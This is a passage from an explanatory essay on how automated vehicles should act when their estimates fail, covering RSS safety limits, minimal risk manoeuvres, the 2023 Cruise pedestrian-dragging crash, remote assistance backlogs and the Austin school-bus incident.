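Limits for pedestrians vary even more. Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² and move no faster than 2 m/s. The RSS example uses an acceleration of 2 m/s² and includes a child running at about 2.8 m/s. Within two seconds, that child could be 1.6 m beyond the edge of a reachable set based on the 2 m/s cap.

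Choosing a limit still requires a rough judgement of probability. A designer who assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² has in effect decided that harder braking is too rare to plan for. Traffic records can support that decision, but only for the roads and drivers they cover.

The planner also has to apply the right limits to each object. In Tempe, Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary. A reachable set based on that assumption would have stayed in one place while the woman walked into the car's path. The limits for an unidentified object need to be wide enough to cover the motion of anything it might plausibly be.

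Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Taş and colleagues object that RSS relies on 40 parameters, which makes it hard to apply across situations. IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, covers part of this problem. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users, such as how hard a leader might brake, that a safety model should include in common driving situations, but it does not set the values. Two companies could follow it with braking limits of 8 and 10 m/s² for the leader and keep gaps that differ by 5 m.

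### Collisions that the rules allow

RSS is designed to prevent a car from causing collisions, which is a weaker goal than preventing collisions. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while the car has a green one. RSS allows the car to assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it can approach at normal speed. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake, but if she steps out too late for that and the car hits her, then under RSS the car is not responsible.

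Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee covers only legal behaviour. They reply that their prediction method can widen a road user's reachable set after that person breaks a rule. This helps with a driver who has already been speeding, but not with someone whose first violation is stepping in front of the car.

The best argument for accepting such limits is that no car can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent the vehicles around it from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car required to avoid every situation where this could happen would have to stay in the car park. They add that there would be no collisions if all road users followed RSS. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*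 (2025) makes the weaker claim that accidents become rare if all vehicles comply. Neither claim gives a collision rate for streets where many people do not follow the rules of RSS.

Responsibility is also a poor measure of harm. A child who runs into the road may have broken a rule, but that doesn't make her injuries less severe. A planner can use RSS as a minimum standard and still slow down near a school, where children are more likely to make mistakes.

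### The freezing robot problem

Wider limits protect against more kinds of behaviour but leave the car fewer permitted moves. If they rule out every move, the car stays where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

Suppose a car needs three seconds to drive over a busy crossing, and its planner assumes that pedestrians can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction. Anyone within 6 m of the car's path could step in front of it, so it has to wait until that area is empty. If the designers raise the limit to 2.8 m/s to allow for running children, the area extends to 8.4 m. Outside a railway station, that area might not be empty for hours. A human driver would creep forward and expect people to let the car through, but the planner's limits don't account for that cooperation.

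Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that ordinary manoeuvres stay well within RSS distances when the parameters are reasonable, and they point to a demonstration in which a car merged through complex traffic. But the problem is real, since they had to relax their rule for hidden children to let the car drive at a practical speed.

Pek and Althoff rely on the escape path instead. Their planner can start along a path it cannot verify to the end, as long as the car can still escape from the part it is about to drive. The planner tries again in the next cycle, when other road users have moved and some dangers may have gone. The low intervention rate near Munich supports this reply for ordinary commuter traffic. But the human driver had the right of way on most of the route, so the trips provide little evidence about dense crowds.

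Fail-safe planning also depends on the escape maneuver ending somewhere safe. When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicles behind it, because traffic law requires them to keep their distance. If a driver behind is following too closely, the car can be rear-ended even if it carries out a verified stop as planned.

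## Stopping as the default action, and when it does harm

A verified escape path usually ends with the car stopped. J3016, a guide to the levels of driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International (2021), calls this state a minimal risk condition. It is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Its purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash. The movement that brings the car to this state, such as braking in its lane or pulling over to the kerb, is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

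### How much "minimal risk" promises

The definition requires only a lower crash risk, so a car can meet it and still be in a dangerous place. Under J3016, the car may stop in its current path, stop outside the traffic lanes or drive back to the depot, depending on what has failed and where. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard.

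This definition of a minimal risk condition also covers only crashes, so a car that stops across the exit of a fire station has reached that condition even if it delays a fire engine. The British definition in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) is wider, because it covers "a collision or other loss". The United Nations text on automated driving uses a weaker term, "mitigated risk condition". SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise that text, notes that companies need not report a car that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, and that the text does not define an unsafe place.

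J3016 also does not cover every case in which a car has no usable estimate. Its fallback begins when something malfunctions or the car leaves its operational design domain. Neither has happened when a car meets an unidentified shape on a mapped street in good weather, so designers have to decide for themselves which missing estimates justify ending a trip.

An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best stop the car can make with whatever still works. The expected condition is the best stop a fully working automated driving system could make with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be unable to detect whether its way to the shoulder is clear, and may have to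 stop in the lane. The system has then failed, even if no better stop was attainable, because the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder.

Without this distinction, the essay argues, the idea becomes circular, because any car that stops has reached the best condition available to it. The essay concedes that it is hard to say where the automated driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator could belong to either. The distinction is still useful here because a missing estimate often results from a limitation of the system rather than the road. A company could not excuse a stop in a fast lane just by showing that the car had no estimate of what was beside it.

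### Five manoeuvres compared

Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Minimal risk manoeuvre* notes that a car at full speed on a motorway may need a very different manoeuvre from a slow urban shuttle. The choice also depends on the information the car still has.

| Manoeuvre | What the car must still know | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and continue | That it will recognise a hazard in time to stop at the lower speed | A collision with the hazard, or a rear-end collision |
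| Hold position, if already stationary | Whether anything is about to hit it | A rear-end collision, a blocked road, or continued pressure on a trapped person |
| Stop in lane | How much room it has ahead, how close the traffic behind is, and whether it is on a junction or railway crossing | A rear-end collision, a blocked road, or passengers stranded in traffic |
| Pull over | All of the above, plus where the kerb is and whether anyone is beside, in front of or under the car | A collision with a cyclist or pedestrian on the way |
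| Leave the road for a car park or depot | Nearly everything that ordinary driving requires | Any harm that a faulty car can cause while it keeps driving |

Carrying on unchanged is a default too, as in Tempe, where Uber's action suppression delayed braking for a second.

Slowing is often a good first response because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. It also keeps the other manoeuvres available.

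The harm from stopping in lane depends partly on how hard the car brakes. Suppose the car and the vehicle behind are both travelling at 12 m/s, 8 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car also brakes at 6 m/s², the vehicle behind hits it at a closing speed of about 9 m/s. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², the gap never falls below 4.6 m. But the gentler stop takes 36 m instead of 12 m, which leaves only 4 m to spare if an unidentified shape is 40 m ahead.

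The ISO (2024) standard on minimal risk manoeuvres sets requirements and tests for two kinds of stop, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, according to ASN's catalogue entry *Systèmes de transport intelligents*. A car that can no longer detect its lane markings could still make a straight stop, but on a bend this would take it out of its lane.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors largely owned, matched the manoeuvre to what the car could still do. Cruise (2024) describes five degraded states in a filing to California regulators. With a minor fault, the car could finish its shift. With a more serious one, it completed its trip under tighter limits and went back to base. In the third state it had to pull over, and in the fourth it had to slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped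 quickly in its lane.

This order makes sense for equipment faults, because the manoeuvres become simpler as the car loses abilities. But a car whose sensors, computers and brakes all work can still not know where a pedestrian is, and a ranking based on equipment would then allow it to attempt a demanding manoeuvre.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

That night in San Francisco, an unoccupied Cruise car drove through an intersection beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

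The engineering firm Exponent analysed the Cruise car's data, and Cruise included a redacted version of the analysis in its filing. The table combines Exponent's timings with Koopman's reconstruction. Times are in seconds from the Cruise car's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car begins tracking the pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
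| −2.0 | The car loses its track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
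| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Between 1.83 and 8.8 seconds, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* (Krisher, 2023) reported that she suffered critical injuries and that one of the car's tyres pinned her. The Nissan had also hit her, so it is hard to say how much of the harm the dragging caused, but Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

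A simple default of braking could have helped before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have stopped about 9 m short of the point of contact if it had begun braking at a gentle 3 m/s² half a second after the Nissan hit her.

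The car would have needed only a rule to slow down when someone nearby has just been hit, not a prediction of where she would land. Such a rule should cause few false alarms, because cars rarely pass a pedestrian collision.

### How the pullover depended on a failed estimate

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software didn't have good information about any of these, but it handled the missing information in different ways.

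The car could not consistently classify the woman in the moments before impact. Its designers had set the collision software to err on the side of caution by treating anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Exponent's report for Cruise concludes that the failed classification therefore made no difference to what the car did after the impact.

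The software had no equally cautious default for the location of the impact and used the latest tracking data instead. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software located her at the side of the car. It therefore ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, as it did for side impacts, instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact.

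The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not classify the position as a place to stop, and the car drove on to find another. According to Exponent, the car would have stayed still if the software had located the impact correctly. A correct map would probably have kept it still too.

Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but it could do so only if the software had located the woman correctly. The software chose this manoeuvre after a collision, when its estimate of her position was least reliable. A collision is one of the events most likely to make such an estimate wrong, because it can damage sensors and push a person into the blind area beside or beneath the car, where tracking fails.

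The car also stood still for only about 0.05 seconds, which left almost no time to gather better evidence. That is half a planning cycle for a car that replans ten times a second. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

The car stopped dragging her because her body interfered with the wheels. The software treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car's motion, without recognising that someone was underneath. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

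Remote staff could not prevent the drag because they connected after the pullover had begun. The evidence for what they saw is second-hand, from notes a Cruise employee took when interviewing them. The law firm investigating for Cruise never managed to speak to them. The timing matters more than their accounts, since no one could have assessed the scene and replied in 0.05 seconds.

### Staying still as the remedy

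In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 driverless systems. It reported that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October crash. The filing does not specify whether the new software keeps the car still after every collision with a person or only when it recognises certain kinds of impact. In the second case, a car could fail to recognise the impact and make the same mistake again.

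Cruise estimated from driving records and simulations that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Counting crashes would have given a much wider range. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles, and one such collision in that distance is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

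If a car stops with a tyre on someone's leg, the tyre keeps pressing on it while the car stays still, but moving can make the injury worse in ways the car cannot predict. When emergency crews reached the scene, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place until they had freed the woman.

### When staying still does harm

The risk of being hit from behind begins while the car is braking. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers a recall of the software on 1,194 cars because they might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise had found eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related.

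Cruise listed three possible causes of the braking. The software could mispredict the path of a road user close behind, the sensors could lose precision because that road user was too close, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. In all three cases, the car would have braked in response to a bad estimate.

Cruise filed the recall at NHTSA's request but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That may be true, but it does not show that a particular default is safe. A car designed to brake hard whenever an estimate was missing would brake more often, and the low rate Cruise measured would no longer apply. The eight collisions also involved sudden braking, so they are little help in judging the danger to a car that has been standing in a lane for several minutes. That danger depends on the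 speed of the traffic, how far away other drivers can see the car, and whether its hazard lights are on.

A passenger whose car has stopped in a live lane can stay inside and risk a rear-end collision, or get out into traffic. Neither is a good choice on a fast road, but on a quiet street the stop may only make the passenger late.

A stop can also affect people far from the car. One stopped car may be a nuisance, but if many cars with the same default stop in response to the same event, they can block several streets, as Waymo's cars did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A designer who multiplies the estimated harm from one stop by the number of cars will underestimate the total, because drivers who could go around one stopped car may be unable to get past ten.

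Cruise may have made its cars pull over after a collision partly to avoid blocking roads. The company said it designed the manoeuvre to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars blocked traffic, could have pushed designers towards moving the car quickly. The published evidence does not show how Cruise weighed safety against disruption, but clearing the lane quickly left no time to check for a trapped person.

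### NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes

Emergency crews suffer the most serious disruption. Before the October crash, Cruise had already clashed with San Francisco officials over cars that interfered with emergency responders. Nearly three years after the crash, on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found a "clear pattern" of such interference over the previous several months.

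The agency described three kinds of incident:

- Cars drove directly into active emergency scenes.
- Cars blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters.
- Cars failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

NHTSA called the inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system can fall short even when nothing in it has broken. It rejected the argument that they are rare "edge cases", told developers to focus on the problem immediately, and said it would arrange meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. It added that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines and jail.

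The letter doesn't name any company or give the number of incidents or a rate per mile. It also doesn't show how many of the blocked crews met a car that had stopped by default rather than one that was driving slowly or had taken a wrong turn. It is good evidence that the problem has happened repeatedly, but it cannot show whether stopping causes more obstruction than the alternatives.

Stopping more readily would not solve all three problems. A car that drives into an emergency scene should have stopped or turned away earlier, but one that blocks an ambulance may need to move. Software that detects only that something unusual is happening cannot distinguish these situations. Stopping before the scene is usually better than stopping inside it, but the car still needs to leave a path for emergency vehicles, so it has to determine where they are coming from.

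### Choosing the default by what is missing

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) based the choice of manoeuvre on the state of the vehicle and its environment. The Cruise crash shows why designers should also consider what information the car is missing. If it cannot identify a distant shape, it can slow down and look again. If it cannot measure the depth of water ahead, it should stop before reaching it. If it has lost the sensors on one side, it should avoid moving towards that side, even if this means stopping in the lane. If it cannot tell how close the traffic behind is, it should brake gently whenever it has enough room ahead.

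After an impact, the missing fact may be where the person is. Koopman argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves at all. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this requires positive evidence that no one is in the way. Suppose that:

- staying in the lane has an expected loss of 2
- moving has a loss of 1,000 if someone is under the car and no loss otherwise

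Moving is then the better choice only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.002. Suppose this probability is 0.3 just after the impact, and the sensors cover so little of the space beneath the car that they miss a trapped person nine times in ten. If they detect nobody, the probability falls only to about 0.28 by Bayes' theorem, still about 140 times the limit. Repeated readings from the same sensors add almost no information, because the blind spot doesn't move.

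Seeing the injured person on the pavement is much stronger evidence that no one is under the car, provided that the car hit only one person. A sensor that covers the space beneath the car, or someone at the scene who looks underneath, could also provide such evidence. Software that assumed the way was clear after ten seconds without a detection would repeat the Cruise error, because the passage of time doesn't show that the space is empty.

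But a car should not always stay still. If it has stopped on a railway crossing and a train is coming, the expected loss from staying might be 400. If the probability that someone is under the car is 0.28, moving has an expected loss of 280, so it is the less bad choice. Designers can allow for such cases by specifying them in advance and requiring clear evidence of the greater danger before the car moves.

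After most collisions, staying still briefly does much less harm than moving blindly. Koopman considers a brief wait for remote assistance justified even if it disrupts traffic. During that wait, the car can turn on its hazard lights, warn its passengers and send its camera images to someone who may recognise what the software has missed.

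## Asking a person for help

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The vehicle still steers and brakes itself, whereas in remote driving that person does both. Asking for help is an attractive default for a car that can't make sense of a scene, because a person may recognise the scene at a glance, but it works only if someone is free to answer and answers correctly.

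In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Most of what the public knows about it comes from their replies and from Waymo's own explanations.

### From request to reply

The process begins when the automated driving system sends a request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern and the car asks which lane they close. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, uses remote assistance for similar problems, such as unusual road closures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo explains in its letter to Markey that a car may also ask as an extra check, even when it can confidently proceed. None of the companies told Markey how uncertain the software must be before it asks.

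At Waymo, the agent who takes the request sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Nearly everything the agent knows about the scene therefore comes from the car's own sensors. This makes remote assistance much better for interpreting what the sensors recorded than for supplying measurements they missed. For example, an agent may understand a police officer's gestures better than the software does, but they can't see past a van that blocks the cameras or measure the depth of muddy water from video.

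The reply may be a simple yes or no. For harder requests, a Waymo agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. Motional's cars send a plan along with the request, and the agent either approves it or suggests another.

Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for an agent to reply, and the company says they resolve most questions before the reply arrives. Motional's cars have usually stopped or are moving very slowly by the time they ask for help. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

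Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after they detect a collision, whether or not an agent confirms the collision. This default deserves more scrutiny than it has received. A Cruise car did much the same in October 2023, and remote staff connected too late to stop it dragging a pedestrian. Waymo didn't explain in its letter how the car would first check for a person underneath.

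All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, an agent suggests a path, but the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross. The car can check the suggested path against what its sensors detect. When it requests help because its own evidence is unclear, it has much less to check the answer against.

### What the Senate inquiry found

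*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares the companies' answers. The table combines figures from that comparison with details from the companies' letters. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the person.

| Company | Can the person move the vehicle? | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
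| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Only onto a road shoulder, at 2 mph; not used outside training as of February 2026 | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats these delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

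For most requests, the network probably adds less delay than the agent, who has to study the images and choose a reply. At 12 m/s, a car covers 3.6 m while a signal travels to a US centre and back at 150 ms each way. Waymo puts the average total delay at "a matter of seconds", and in ten seconds the car would cover 120 m. If an unidentified shape is 40 m ahead, the car has to slow down before it can usefully ask about it. Waymo told Markey that it does not design these requests to help with real-time collision avoidance.

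In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), or about one agent for every 43 cars. This can be enough because each agent answers a request and then returns to a shared pool, rather than watching particular cars.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. No other company in the inquiry uses agents overseas. Markey's office objects that road rules differ between countries and that distance adds delay and security risks. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and that a US team handles collisions and other complex events.

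The inquiry's most important finding is that every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how close the agents are to their limit or what share of their answers are wrong. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, but these shares don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

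### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes videos of Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars' software treats a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

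Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and it says they worked in smaller power cuts. It has not published the number of requests, the longest wait or the number of cars that got stuck, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate.

### How a backlog grows

A small increase in caution can overwhelm the people who answer cars' requests for help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. During a power cut, 1,000 cars are on the road and each reaches an unlit traffic light every five minutes, which makes 200 encounters a minute. If the cars ask for help in more than one in ten of these encounters, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them.

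If the cars ask for help at one dark signal in ten, 20 requests arrive each minute, which is as many as the team can answer. Because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, about 20 would typically be waiting after half an hour. If the cars ask at two signals in ten, 40 requests arrive each minute and the team can answer only half of them. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 30 minutes for an answer.

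This assumes that cars keep driving and sending new requests while they wait. If each car instead stops until it gets a reply, the backlog grows more slowly, to about 350 cars after half an hour. It eventually levels off at 500, when half the fleet is stopped, with each car waiting 25 minutes for a reply, and the other half sends requests only as fast as the team can clear them.

A shared pool of assistants works on ordinary days because different cars are uncertain at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of cars can become uncertain about the same thing within minutes. A designer who tested one car at a time would miss this problem, because an assistant would be free and a car that asked twice as often would only wait another 30 seconds now and then.

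The operator could double the team or halve the share of signals at which cars ask for help. Because the cars are all uncertain for the same reason, it could also answer them all at once by telling every car that the power is out. Waymo did something similar when it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders.

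Fewer checks could also mean that agents catch fewer mistakes. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's plan, Waymo loses little by dropping most of the checks, but it hasn't published how often they told a car to wait.

### Criticism of Waymo's response

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to where Waymo's cars waited for remote assistance. SAE International's Level 4 is for systems that can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while Level 3 systems may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that Level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that, while awaiting remote assistance, pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. He wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition.

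Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the company might also have managed its queue of requests badly. He has seen driverless car companies use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would on its own. Waymo confirmed the backlog but did not say how it had chosen which requests to answer first.

The order in which agents answer requests matters because some of the cars were blocking each other. If one Waymo car is stuck behind another and asks for help first, agents who answer requests in the order they arrive will start with a car that can't move. A better system would identify the car at the front and help it first.

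In an interview for the Insurance Journal report, Koopman called the power cut a warning. He argued that regulators should require proof that driverless cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also disable the mobile network, so cars could not send requests or receive answers. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed recovery crews.

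Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue calculation supports this, because a team that can barely keep up with 1,000 cars during a power cut would fall behind with 2,000, even if each car behaved the same way.

Waymo eventually paused its service, as city officials urged people to stay off the streets. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This suggests another safeguard, reducing the number of cars on the road before the queue grows too long. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer cars available when necessary.

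### The school bus in Austin

The answers came too late in San Francisco. In Austin, Texas, a car received a wrong answer, according to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

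A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human driver in another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the agent had seen old images because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake. The car and the bus had both stopped, so an ordinary network delay is also an unlikely cause.

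The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the car had asked about the bus and the signals separately, it could have compared each answer with its own camera images. Other drivers were also passing the bus, which may have made stopping seem unnecessary. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", and as of September 2026 it had not determined a probable cause.

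Waymo designs its cars to refuse unsafe paths, but this car accepted the answer. The road ahead may well have been clear, but a child could step out from in front of the bus, which can hide them from an oncoming car.

### The recall and the recall query

Waymo had already recalled its software because of a different problem with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Software that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After stopping for a school bus, a car could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

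Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations between the start of the school year and 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He suggests Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. With either measure, Waymo could have kept operating without relying on its software or a remote agent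 to interpret the bus's signals.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in an earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA still listed it as open at the start of December 2026.

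The November update may have fixed the original fault even though incidents continued. It was meant to stop cars from prioritizing clearing the road over waiting for the bus, and it couldn't correct an agent's wrong answer about the signals. NHTSA's summary of the query does not show how many of the later incidents involved remote assistance.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the number of citations also depends on how passing vehicles are detected. Austin's buses have cameras that record them, while Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing a car pass.

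### How much weight should one answer carry?

Suppose a car puts the probability that a school bus's signals are active at 0.5 and asks an agent whether they are. Suppose also that agents answer this kind of question correctly 99 times in 100. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. If the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to 0.01 by Bayes' theorem.

If passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the probability that the signals are active is below 0.001. One "No" from an agent is therefore not enough to justify going, even if the agent is rarely wrong. If the software treats the answer as a fact, it will set the probability to zero even though the agent could be wrong. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer against its own evidence.

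Asking a second agent could help. If the two agents' errors are independent, a second "No" lowers the probability to about 0.0001, and the car can go. But glare on the cameras could mislead both agents, just as it could mislead two run-time monitors. The car should also keep checking for the lights and stop arms itself.

Rare mistakes add up in a large fleet. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. If agents answered a question on one trip in ten and got one answer in 1,000 wrong, they would give about 40 wrong answers a week. Most would probably be harmless, but a few could concern a school bus or a fallen pedestrian.

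Waymo tests its agents on each type of request before they handle it live, and takes them off live work after a mistake until they retrain. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed an industry best practice. The wrong answer in Austin came after that audit. An audit of training and procedures can't show how often agents are wrong, and Waymo hasn't published an error rate.

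Second opinions would also make a backlog worse. If every request needed two answers, the ten assistants in the earlier example could clear only ten requests a minute instead of 20. They would fall behind in a power cut even if cars asked at one dark signal in ten. An operator could reserve second opinions for cases such as a stopped school bus, where a wrong answer could kill a child and waiting usually does little harm. At a dark traffic signal, where a queue of waiting cars can block the junction, the car can fall back on the four-way-stop rule.

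## Writing a default policy and testing it

Waiting at a stopped school bus and taking turns at a dark junction are both defaults that someone has to write down before the trip. A complete default policy has six parts, and if any of them is missing, the car will sometimes have to act in a way that nobody chose in advance.

| Part | What it specifies | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that makes an estimate unusable | The planner uses whatever number the software has stored |
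| Default action | An action for each kind of missing knowledge | The car slows for deep water as it would for a drifting bag |
| Next option | What to do if the default is unavailable | The car attempts a manoeuvre it cannot complete |
| Condition for resuming | The evidence that allows the car to move again | A timer runs out and the car drives on |
| Fleet limit | How many cars may fall back in one area before the operator steps in | Stopped cars block several streets |
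| Records | What the software stores each time | The operator never learns whether the default works |

### A policy for the unidentified shape

This example uses the earlier scene, in which a car travelling at 12 m/s detects a shape in its lane 40 m ahead. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

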